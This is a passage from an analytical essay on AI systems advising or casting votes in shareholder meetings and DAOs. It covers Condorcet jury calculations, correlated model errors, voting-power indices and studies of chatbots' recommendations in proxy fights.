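Lee and Souther also compared Llama's answers with how shareholders voted. Among proposals that ISS supported, those Llama also supported averaged 40.2 percent of the vote, and those it opposed averaged 33.9 percent. Once they adjusted for the company, the type of proposal and ISS's own view, a "for" from Llama was associated with only about 1.3 percentage points more support, so its answer adds only a little information about what shareholders want.

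One of Lee and Souther's tests comes closer to measuring whether the model was right. When Llama supported an environmental or social proposal that then failed, the company tended to have more serious environmental or social incidents in the following year. ISS's recommendations didn't predict these incidents, and neither ISS nor Llama predicted governance ones. Llama may have recognized risky companies, or it may have benefited from hindsight, since a model released in 2024 may have been trained on reports of an oil spill in 2015. Lee and Souther told the model to ignore later information and found that removing company names barely changed its agreement with ISS. That makes it unlikely that Llama had memorized ISS's recommendations, but it doesn't rule out that Llama had memorized the incidents.

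### A representative for each investor

In the systems above, the investor gets somebody else's policy. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose to start from the investor instead. Each person with money in a mutual fund would have an AI representative that predicted how they would vote on each proposal. The fund would weight each prediction by the person's share of the fund and add them up:

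estimated support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *v* is an investor's share of the fund's money and *p* is the predicted chance that they would support the proposal. For a fund with three investors, the sum might look like this:

| Investor | Share of fund (*v*) | Predicted chance of support (*p*) | *v* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Chloe | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
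| Total | 1.0 | | 0.54 |

The fund still has to turn 0.54 into votes. It could vote 54 percent of its shares for the proposal. It could first round each investor's prediction to a yes or a no, which would count Ana and Chloe as supporters and put 70 percent of the shares in favor. Or it could vote all its shares with the majority, so 100 percent would go to the proposal. Fulay and colleagues leave the choice open, but it matters a good deal when the model is slightly off. If the model underestimates each investor's support by five points, the total falls to 0.49. A fund that votes proportionally would then cast 49 percent of its shares for the proposal instead of 54, while a fund that votes with the majority would switch all its shares to "against".

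Such an error is plausible because the representatives have so much in common. In the simpler version of the proposal, everyone uses the same model, and only the description of the investor changes. The alternative, training the model further on individuals' preferences, may predict better but could fail on unfamiliar topics. Fulay and colleagues also cite evidence that language models predict majority groups' opinions better than minorities', although detailed personal information seems to reduce the gap.

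One proposal is to build the profile by asking investors about their background and policy views, with some open-ended questions, and to update the answers before important meetings. The representative would report each vote and its reasons to the investor, who could correct it. Long interviews probably work best. An hour-long interview takes time the investor could spend reading the merger documents, but it would serve for every later vote.

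Of these designs, only this one aims directly at the voter's wishes, and it has not yet been tested in an experiment. Fulay and colleagues recommend having investors vote on real proposals and checking whether the model can predict their votes.

A further ambition is for AI representatives to eventually vote as investors would if they had far more time and knowledge, but this would be much harder to test. Suppose Ana says she opposes a merger and her representative votes for it. It may have predicted correctly what she would think after a week of study, or it may have predicted wrongly. The only way to find out is to give Ana the week to study, which researchers could do for a sample of investors but not for everyone.

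Adding up predictions also leaves out discussion, in which people sometimes change their minds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a design that tries to restore it. Each person's agent learns their views, deliberates with the other agents, and then returns to the person for revision.

### NEAR's planned AI delegate

NEAR is a blockchain network whose token holders vote through a body called House of Stake. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* described three planned products. The first, due at the end of 2025, was a dashboard on which AI would evaluate proposals. The second, due in early 2026, was an AI delegate that would vote according to those evaluations. The third, to follow the delegate, was an agent that would add and remove committee members.

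The dashboard's first criteria were whether a proposal was clear, complete and correctly formatted, and whether it fitted NEAR's mission and current priorities. None of these depended on what a particular token holder wanted, so the first delegate would have worked more like a shared voting policy than a personal representative. The plan was for users to later copy the delegate and adapt it with their own criteria or data. These copies would have started from the same evaluations, and the dashboard ran all its AI features on one service, NEAR AI Cloud.

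NEAR released the dashboard as an early test version. According to NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*, the developers planned to include a preview of the delegate before the end of 2025, but after reading users' feedback they decided to improve existing features instead. The chatbot had failed one tester at the first step of the pipeline by giving generic advice on how to create a proposal instead of House of Stake's procedure. The developers then gave the chatbot access to House of Stake's documents.

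The AI delegate is missing from House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 and the quarterly list in NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap*. House of Stake's website still describes a later phase in which autonomous delegates represent thousands of users. So NEAR seems to have postponed or dropped the delegate, and there is no voting record to study.

Demand may have been low anyway. By March 2026, only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote had delegated to anyone else, and House of Stake paused its program of officially endorsed human delegates. When NEAR released the test version of the dashboard, one forum member praised it but thought it was too early to trust an agent with much voting power, and suggested a cap.

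### DAO-AI's 92.5 percent

Agostino Capponi and colleagues at Columbia University and IBM built an agent with a much longer record, though only in simulation. Their paper, *DAO-AI*, tests the agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. More than half the proposals came from two related protocols, Balancer and Aura.

The agent used four tools, which fetched the proposal and its voting history from Snapshot, scored the sentiment of the forum discussion, tracked the vote as it developed, and measured changes in the token's price and in the money deposited in the protocol. The prompt instructed the model to find similar past proposals and treat a fall in price or deposits after them as a warning. The model then had to choose the option that would do most for the organization's long-term growth and explain why. Individual holders' wishes were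 considered only as part of the forum sentiment score.

The agent's choice matched the final result on 92.5 percent of proposals, while the average voter agreed with the result 76.6 percent of the time. Capponi and colleagues overstate the agent's ability when they conclude that it could stand in for an average voter, because most of these votes were hardly in doubt. The winning option took a mean of 94 percent of the voting power and a median of 99 percent. Such landslides are still common. EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* reports that in November 2026 House of Stake approved a cut in the creation of new NEAR tokens with 99.96 percent support. Any advisor that habitually votes yes would have matched that result.

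A rule that approves every proposal scores exactly the share of proposals that pass, so if 95 of 100 pass, it scores 95 percent. A careful advisor that catches four of the five failures but wrongly opposes seven of the proposals that pass scores 92 percent. It looks worse, even though the rule that always approves never warns against any proposal.

Capponi and colleagues don't report what always approving would score, but we can estimate it roughly for proposals with a simple yes-or-no choice. They label 2,553 of these as calling for a change and 398 as not. If the labels record which side won, always approving would score 86.5 percent, and the agent's 94.3 percent is a real improvement. But a note in the paper suggests the labels record only what each proposal asked for. In that case, the pass rate is unknown and the agent may have had no advantage.

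The comparison with human voters also mixes two kinds of average. The agent's 92.5 percent is averaged over proposals, while the humans' 76.6 percent is averaged over people who voted at least five times. Each person counts equally, so those who voted mainly on disputed proposals pull the human figure down. Averaging the paper's human figures over proposals instead gives about 88 percent, which cuts the gap from 16 points to 4. On another measure in the paper, the share of voting power on the same side, the agent scores 91.2 percent and humans score 90.8 percent.

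Contested votes are a fairer test of the agent, and they are also the votes where an advisor with many followers could change the result. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome 54.2 percent of the time. On the 118 of these that were yes-or-no proposals, it matched 58.1 percent of the time, but random guessing could score almost that high on so few proposals.

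Even these figures are questionable, because the winning options in the contested votes averaged only 37 percent of the voting power, although most of the votes had two main options. Either many voters chose "abstain" or the data contain some wrong outcomes. Still, in these figures the agent's choice had the support of 67 percent of the voters on average but only 45 percent of the voting power, so on disputed questions the agent was closer to ordinary members than to large holders. Anyone who thinks a DAO should follow the majority of its members rather than the majority of its tokens would count that in the agent's favor.

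The agent probably didn't simply copy the running tally. When Capponi and colleagues withheld the tally and the forum discussion, its agreement fell only slightly, to 91.7 percent, and it changed its choice on only 134 proposals. These results are equally consistent with a model that reads proposals well and one that approves nearly everything.

They also tried to test whether the agent was right by looking at the token's price and the protocol's deposits within three days of the vote. For yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, the price rose after 45.9 percent of the options the agent backed and after 45.7 percent of those the DAO adopted. The paper calls the agent's decisions "economically consistent" based on figures like these. But the agent and the DAO nearly always agreed, so the two percentages describe almost the same set of proposals and were almost bound to be close.

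Three days is too short to judge most decisions anyway. Suppose a good decision adds 0.5 percent to a token's value, while ordinary price swings over the period have a standard deviation of 10 percent. The price will rise after about 52 percent of good decisions and 50 percent of pointless ones. Traders may also have priced in the result before voting ended, and a grant or a software upgrade can take months to succeed or fail. Only the cases where the agent and the DAO disagreed could show whether the agent's judgment was better, but the DAO's choice took effect in those cases, so the price never reflected the effects of the agent's choice.

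## What shared advice does to a collective decision

In Malenko and Malenko's model, an advisor that is right more often than any of its users can still make their joint decision worse, because its followers all repeat its mistakes. A much older result about majority voting lets us calculate how many users can follow the advisor before this happens.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version for a vote between two options, one of which is correct. This version assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy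 approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

Suppose 101 shareholders vote on a merger that will either raise or lower the company's value, and each has a 60 percent chance of judging it correctly. A correct decision takes 51 correct votes. The chance of getting them is the sum, over every *k* from 51 to 101, of

C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*),

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. The sum is 97.9 percent. The voters are individually not much better than a coin, but about 61 of them are right on average, and ten more errors than usual is an unlikely accident.

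Independence is the condition that fails most easily. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent if they have all read the same misleading document.

### From 101 voters to one

Now suppose the shareholders can consult an AI advisor that is right 80 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. If all 101 shareholders follow it, each one's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. But the group is then right exactly as often as the advisor, so the group's accuracy falls from 97.9 to 80 percent.

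If only *k* shareholders follow, the group's accuracy is

0.8 × (chance that at least 51 − *k* of the others are right) + 0.2 × (chance that at least 51 of the others are right).

| Followers | Correct votes needed from the others if the advisor is wrong | Group accuracy when the advisor is right | Group accuracy when it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 of 101 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
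| 3 | 51 of 98 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 51 of 91 | 99.9% | 81.0% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 51 of 81 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 86.7% |
| 41 | 51 of 60 | over 99.9% | 0.003% | 80.0% |
| 101 | none left | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Shared advice can do much more harm than good, because the group was already right 98 percent of the time without it. When 20 shareholders follow bad advice, 63 percent of the other 81 must be right to outvote them, and on average only 60 percent are. With 41 followers, 85 percent of the rest would have to be right, so the followers in effect decide the vote alone, though they are only two fifths of the voters.

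The damage starts at a predictable point. If a fraction *f* of voters follow a wrong recommendation, the correct votes make up *p*(1 − *f*) of the total, which is more than half only if

*f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

For *p* = 0.6, the limit is one sixth, or about 17 of the 101 voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a more general limit, taken from Karge's earlier work with colleagues, that also covers votes with more than two options. In this case it is also one sixth. The larger the electorate, the more abruptly accuracy falls once the limit is passed. With 10,001 voters, the group is almost always right if a tenth of them follow the advisor, but right only 80 percent of the time if a fifth do.

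The formula also shows that contested votes are most at risk, because it takes far fewer followers for a wrong advisor to change the result. When 95 percent of voters would get a question right by themselves, the limit is 47 percent, so even a very popular advisor can be wrong without changing the result.

A few followers improve the group's accuracy, which peaks at 98.3 percent with three and falls to slightly below its starting level with six. It falls because the extra followers give the advisor more weight than its own 80 percent accuracy justifies. The advisor's recommendation multiplies the odds that an option is correct by 4 (0.8/0.2), while one shareholder's opinion multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Since 1.5 to the power 3.4 is about 4, the advisor should have the weight of roughly three and a half voters, but twenty followers give it the weight of 20.

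Suppose a shareholder cares only about the outcome, and 20 of the other 100 shareholders follow the advisor. Her vote matters only if those 100 split evenly. If they do, the advisor is 99.9 percent certain to be wrong, because if it were right, its followers would nearly always have given its side a majority. She should therefore trust her own judgment. But to work this out she would need to know how many others were following the advisor, and she has little reason to think so hard about a vote that probably won't be decisive.

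### Counting effective voters

Partial copying is harder to see than a bloc of 20 people, so statisticians often summarize it as an average correlation *r* between the votes, or more exactly between whether one voter is right and whether another is. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the share of correct votes swing more from one proposal to the next. A group of *n* correlated voters has the same swings as a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is

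*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 voters and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8 effective voters. Adding people hardly helps. At the same correlation, 1,000 voters count as 4.98, and no number of voters can count as more than 1/*r*, which is 5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models acting as judges and found that they were equivalent to about two independent ones.

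Karge connects this measure to advice. If every voter copies an opinion leader with probability π, and the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, then *r* = π². For an advisor with a different accuracy *a*, the same reasoning gives

*r* = π² × *a*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the voters' average accuracy once they have the advice. Suppose each of the 101 shareholders follows the 80 percent advisor with probability 0.2, so that about 20 do so on any given proposal. Then *q* is 0.64 and *r* is only 0.028. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook in voting records, but it reduces 101 voters to about 27 effective ones.

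Even that figure overstates the group's reliability. Twenty-seven independent voters who are each right 64 percent of the time would reach the correct decision about 93 percent of the time, but this group does so only 87 percent of the time. The formula accounts for how widely the vote totals vary but not for the shape of their distribution, and here most of the wrong decisions occur when the advisor is wrong. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows more generally that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how often a majority is right, and he constructs one family of cases in which correlation makes no difference. The effective number is a useful warning sign, but estimating the actual risk requires knowing what the voters have in common.

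Much of the theory since the 1980s concerns how correlated votes can be before a majority becomes unreliable. The standard reference is Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991; final version 1992). According to Kaniovski, Ladha showed in 1992 that the jury theorem still holds if the average correlation is below a certain limit, which is stricter for larger groups. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review this work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, including a 1989 proof by Boland and colleagues that one highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy however many people vote.

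Braha and de Aguiar also simulated voters who copy their contacts before voting. Votes were more correlated and decisions were worse in networks where a few people had very many contacts than in networks where people mostly copied their neighbors. The simulated voters didn't weigh reasons, so the results show the effect of imitation, not discussion. An AI advisor that everyone consulted would have the most contacts possible in such a network.

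### Sharing a source and sharing a method

The theory doesn't show which kinds of sharing make people's mistakes more correlated in practice. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) has some evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Forecasters who had received the same training were wrong together no more often than those who had received different training. But two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so part of the difference could be due to teammates who already thought alike.

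If the pattern holds for voting, two investors who use the same written policy but gather their own facts should make less similar mistakes than two who have different policies but read the same AI summary. However, the forecasters were people who each applied the method in their own way, unlike a single language model applying one policy for a thousand clients.

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer that they had been told might be unreliable, and from the second round they also saw the others' earlier estimates. The experiment varied where errors entered those estimates. In some groups, the software altered them separately for each reader. In others, it altered an estimate once, before displaying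 it, so several people could see the same wrong number. The groups with shared errors spent more rounds agreeing on a wrong temperature, even though their members didn't trust each other any more than people in the other groups. GPT agents given the same task lost confidence when the numbers were unreliable but weren't misled in the same way.

In a shareholder vote, one kind of error occurs when a reader misunderstands an accurate summary, and the other when the summary itself is wrong for everyone. Individual misreadings mostly cancel out when the votes are counted.

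Advice can also make people's errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task cut a score for shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7, and simulated committees built from the individual diagnoses gained more from voting. The AI system probably corrected errors on the confusing cases that had misled most people, while its users still judged the rest themselves. The 20 followers, by contrast, add no judgment of their own. The harm therefore depends more on how many people would vote the same way if the advisor were wrong than on how many consult it.

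### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a related effect in hiring. It proves that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. The more common worry is that one flaw could affect all of them at once.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it would usually get its own first choice, who can be better on average than the algorithm's second. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does,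 but for some levels of accuracy, both would hire better people if neither had it.

The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In one well-known model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using its rival's ranking.

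The loss can be small. In an example with three candidates, the firms' combined benefit is about 4 percent lower when both use the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Only part of this model fits voting. Shareholders choose their advisors independently, and everyone who uses a benchmark recommendation receives the same answer. But shareholders aren't competing for anything scarce, because one investor's vote for a director doesn't prevent another from voting for the same director. Their loss comes from the way votes are added, so neither the theorem nor its reassuring limit on the harm can be applied directly to a merger vote. A closer match would be several DAO committees using one AI ranking to pick grant recipients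 from the same pool of applicants.

### When no answer is right for everyone

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists common interests as one of the theorem's assumptions, but shareholders often lack them. An investor who owns both companies in a merger may gain from a price that is bad for those who own only the target, and investors voting on a proposal about methane leaks may differ on how much profit they would give up for cleaner air.

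Suppose 56 of an oil company's 101 shareholders want it to publish its methane figures and 45 don't. An advisor with a single policy recommends voting against the proposal, and 20 shareholders follow it without checking, 11 who wanted publication and 9 who didn't. The proposal now fails by 45 votes to 56, although most shareholders wanted it and nobody misunderstood a fact. Ten followers would have been enough to defeat it if six of them came from the majority.

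An AI system that represents each shareholder separately, as Fulay and colleagues propose, can avoid this. It needn't be very accurate if its mistakes are unrelated to one another. If it misjudged one shareholder in ten at random, the proposal would still get about 55 votes. But if it misread the proposal itself, and took a request for published figures as a demand for plant closures, it could cast many supporters' votes the wrong way at once, even if it had recorded their wishes carefully.

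### The power of a bloc

Measures of voting power apply even when a vote has no correct answer. The Banzhaf index measures how often one holder could change the result by switching sides, across every combination of votes the other holders could cast.

In a DAO where nine people hold one token each and five votes win, a holder is decisive when the other eight split four to four. This happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations, or 27 percent. If four of the nine follow the same AI advisor and so vote as a bloc, that bloc decides the result in 30 of the 32 ways the other five can vote. The exceptions are the two in which those five all agree. Each of the five is decisive only when the other four independent holders all vote against the bloc, which happens in 2 of 32 combinations, or about 6 percent.

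| | Share of Banzhaf power before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| The four followers together | 44% | 75% |
| Each of the other five | 11% | 5% |

The Shapley index, which measures how often each holder casts the deciding vote when holders join a coalition in random order, gives the bloc 67 percent of the power. By either measure, the bloc has well over half of the power with 44 percent of the tokens.

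The advisor, or whoever controls it, holds all of that power. Each of the four followers used to be decisive 27 percent of the time, but now none of them is decisive unless they stop following the advisor.

Forming a bloc doesn't always increase its members' combined voting power. Suppose five holders have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 percent of the tokens, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. The three smallest holders together have 36 percent of the Banzhaf power. If they merge, there are three voters with 45, 35 and 20 percent of the tokens. Any two can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. The merged bloc has slightly less power than its members had before, and the largest holder drops from 44 to 33 percent. The holder with 20 percent of the tokens gains power without joining the bloc. Voting-bloc entropy measures the size of blocs, so it is only a rough guide to how often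 a bloc decides the outcome.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and the Shapley index treats every order in which holders could join a coalition as equally likely, so neither accounts for how the holders are likely to vote. On a proposal that nearly everyone supports, a bloc with 75 percent of the measured power may have no effect on the outcome.

### When following is the better choice

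The case against shared advice is weaker when the advisor is accurate enough. If all 101 shareholders follow, the advisor has to be right more than 97.9 percent of the time to improve on independent voting. For a smaller number of followers, let *R* be the group's accuracy when the advisor is right and *W* its accuracy when the advisor is wrong. The advisor then needs an accuracy of at least

(0.979 − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

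That is about 90 percent with 10 followers and 97 percent with 20. An AI system could plausibly reach 98 percent on questions of fact, such as whether a director attended most board meetings. Nobody has shown that one can do so on contested mergers.

The threshold also falls quickly as the number of voters shrinks. If fifteen independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 79 percent of the time, so an advisor that is right 80 percent of the time would slightly improve on them. In practice, fewer voters decide many DAO votes. If three large holders with the same 60 percent accuracy decide a proposal, as often happens in Compound, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time, and they would do better to follow the advisor.

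Shareholders who know almost nothing should also follow the advisor. If each of the 101 shareholders is right only 51 percent of the time, their majority is right 58 percent of the time, far below the advisor's 80 percent. The majority matches the advisor when each shareholder is right about 54 percent of the time. The argument for independent voting therefore depends on a few percentage points of individual accuracy, and it is uncertain whether shareholders who wouldn't otherwise open the documents would reach 54 percent.

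Voters may also lack independence even without an AI system. Suppose all 101 shareholders read the same news. The coverage is sound on four proposals in five, and each shareholder is right 68 percent of the time on those. It is misleading on the fifth, where each is right only 28 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is still 60 percent, but the majority is right 80 percent of the time, because it is almost always right when the coverage is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. These shareholders could all follow the advisor without making the majority less accurate. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that such shared evidence is common in courtrooms and expert panels. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) draws a similar distinction between how votes combine information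 and how good that information is. An advisor could improve such a group's decisions by using other sources, but it would repeat the group's mistake if it relied on the same news.

Finally, independent voting isn't worth the cost for some decisions. If each shareholder needs an hour of reading, valued at $30, to reach 60 percent accuracy, independent voting costs the group $3,030 and raises its accuracy by 17.9 percentage points over free advice. That is worthwhile only if the right decision is worth more than about $17,000 to all the shareholders together. A small DAO grant would fall below that threshold, and a merger at a listed company would be thousands of times above it.

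## How similar AI voting recommendations are

The jury voting calculations assumed that all followers used one advisor. Real shareholders would use different ones, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and in-house systems such as Proxy IQ. Whether these shareholders vote as one bloc or several depends on how often the systems give the same answer and why they do.

### Three reasons for the same answer

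Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot about a fight over board seats, and both are advised to back the activist investor. The advice may match because they used the same model, or because they used rival models that were trained on much the same text and learned to evaluate such questions in the same way. The two models may also evaluate them quite differently but have found the same three press releases.

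| Reason for sameness | Keep fixed | Change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Model and documents | The day, the wording, the user's profile | How often the answer changes |
| Similar training | Documents and question | The model | How often the models are wrong together |
| Same documents | Model and question | The documents, or access to web search | How far the answer moves with them |

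Most comparisons of chatbots vary both the model and the documents it reads, because each chatbot runs its own search. If the answers still match, it is hard to tell whether the models' training or the documents they found explain the agreement.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Average shareholder support for management's resolutions at large US companies was 95.6 percent in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Two advisors that each back 95.6 percent of resolutions, and pick the rest at random, will agree on

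0.956² + 0.044² = 91.6 percent

of them. An agreement rate of 92 percent is therefore no evidence that they have anything in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two advisors achieve. If these two agreed 95 percent of the time, their kappa would be only about 0.4 out of 1. But kappa doesn't separate good agreement from bad, and two advisors that were right about everything would score a perfect 1.

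It is more useful to know how often advisors agree on contested votes and how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models both accepting a false claim, which works equally well for two advisors both getting a vote wrong:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the advisors' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each advisor is wrong on 10 of 100 votes and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1 vote. If the correlation is 0.36, both are wrong on about 4, and if it is 1, both are wrong on all 10.

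The formula works only when the correct answers are known, and for most votes they aren't. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. Researchers could do the same with ballots by asking each model whether an oil company should publish its methane figures and, separately, whether it should keep them private. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses those of models that consistently take the wrong side and so never contradict themselves.

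### Four chatbots on 49 proxy fights

The closest thing to a direct test is *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, 2026), from the communications firm Kekst CNC. It covers 49 contests, over board seats or campaigns to vote down a transaction, that shareholders had decided between 2023 and 2025. On three days in winter 2026, the firm gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same prompt, which asked for advice to investors ahead of the vote. Each model had to recommend management, the activist or a split, meaning at least one seat for each side.

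| | Activist | Management | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| ISS | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| Actual result | 14% | 59% | 27% |

All four models backed management less often than ISS or Glass Lewis did. Estin and colleagues describe this as a lean towards activists, but that fits only ChatGPT and Perplexity. Gemini and Claude backed the activist's whole slate less often than Glass Lewis did and recommended a split more often. The firm's combined headline figures for the models are 45 percent for activists and 37 percent for management, although averaging the four models' individual figures gives 44 and 33.

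The firm doesn't report how often the models agreed about particular companies, and that rate can't be worked out from these totals. ChatGPT and Perplexity have almost the same totals, but they could have agreed on as many as 95 percent of the contests or as few as 3 percent. Gemini and Perplexity could have agreed on at most 65 percent, which is the sum of the smaller of their two figures in each column (35, 23 and 7). They therefore differed on at least a third of the contests, mostly because Gemini suggested a split much more often.

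In 38 percent of the contests, a single model's recommendation also changed at least once over the three days. If that is the rate for a typical model, two people who asked the same chatbot on different days would have got the same advice in 62 to 75 percent of contests. If the firm instead counted every contest in which any of the four models changed its recommendation, the chatbots' advice was more consistent than that.

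This variation doesn't make users of one model independent. *LLM prediction-market* experiments show why.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered the same questions separately, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

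The Kekst CNC figures need some caution because a few responses mentioned the outcome of the vote, even though the prompt told the models to use only information from before it. Management won most of these contests, so hindsight probably raised the models' support for management, and they might back it even less in a live contest. Hindsight would also make the models' recommendations look more alike.

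The firm also has a commercial interest in the result. It advises companies on how to fight activists, and a finding that chatbots favor activists gives boards a reason to hire it. The figures may still be correct, but it would be very useful for someone without a commercial interest to repeat the study.

### Models that quote ISS

The chatbots cited a proxy advisor's support for management in 71 percent of their recommendations for management, more often than any other reason. When they backed the activist, they most often cited poor share performance (73 percent), followed by a proxy advisor's support for the activist (58 percent). Claude cited ISS or Glass Lewis in nearly every recommendation for management.

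An investor who cancels an ISS subscription and asks a chatbot instead may therefore get ISS's opinion back from a source that looks independent. Suppose ISS's clients cast 20 percent of the votes at a company, and users of several AI advisors cast another 20 percent. If the AI advisors produce independent recommendations, defeating ISS's recommendation takes 62.5 percent of the 80 percent of votes not cast by ISS's clients. If the AI advisors all repeat ISS's recommendation, defeating it takes 83 percent of the remaining 60 percent. The market would appear to have more advisors, but influence would be more concentrated than before.

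It is uncertain how much the models follow ISS when they cite it. ISS backed management in 56 percent of contests and no model did so in more than 41 percent, so the models seem to have disagreed with it fairly often. A model may also cite ISS to support a conclusion it would have reached anyway. Running the same contests with the proxy advisors' recommendations removed from the documents would test how much they affect the models' votes.

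ISS's opinion still matters to the people who cast votes directly. *Staying Alive*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, examined S&P 500 companies' meetings in the first half of 2026 and concluded that ISS still influenced the results. Once Glass Lewis stops issuing benchmark recommendations, chatbots will have one fewer standard opinion to quote, which could make ISS's more prominent.

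The models had other sources in common. Nearly a third of their citations were to press releases or automated reprints of them, compared with 6 percent to leading business media. Four models with different preferences can still rely on the same claims by the same two parties.

Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that in an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to a voter with left-leaning views. It attributes this to which sources the models could access. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that in Germany, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the right-wing party AfD much more often than an expert model did. A political lean shared by all chatbots can't easily explain both results, so it would be risky to assume that a bias found in one set of votes will appear in another.

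### Wrong answers that rival models share

Most of the evidence on similar training comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, given to 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

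Comparing the models with random picking makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. On a ballot with two choices, any two advisors that are both wrong must agree. The 60 percent figure is evidence that models have shared tendencies, but it does not estimate how often AI voting advisors will agree.

Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to voting, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted a job. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had judged independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so human recruiters would have rejected them too.

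Newer models also make correlated errors, even across model families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of questions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38, so using models from different families barely reduced the overlap in errors.

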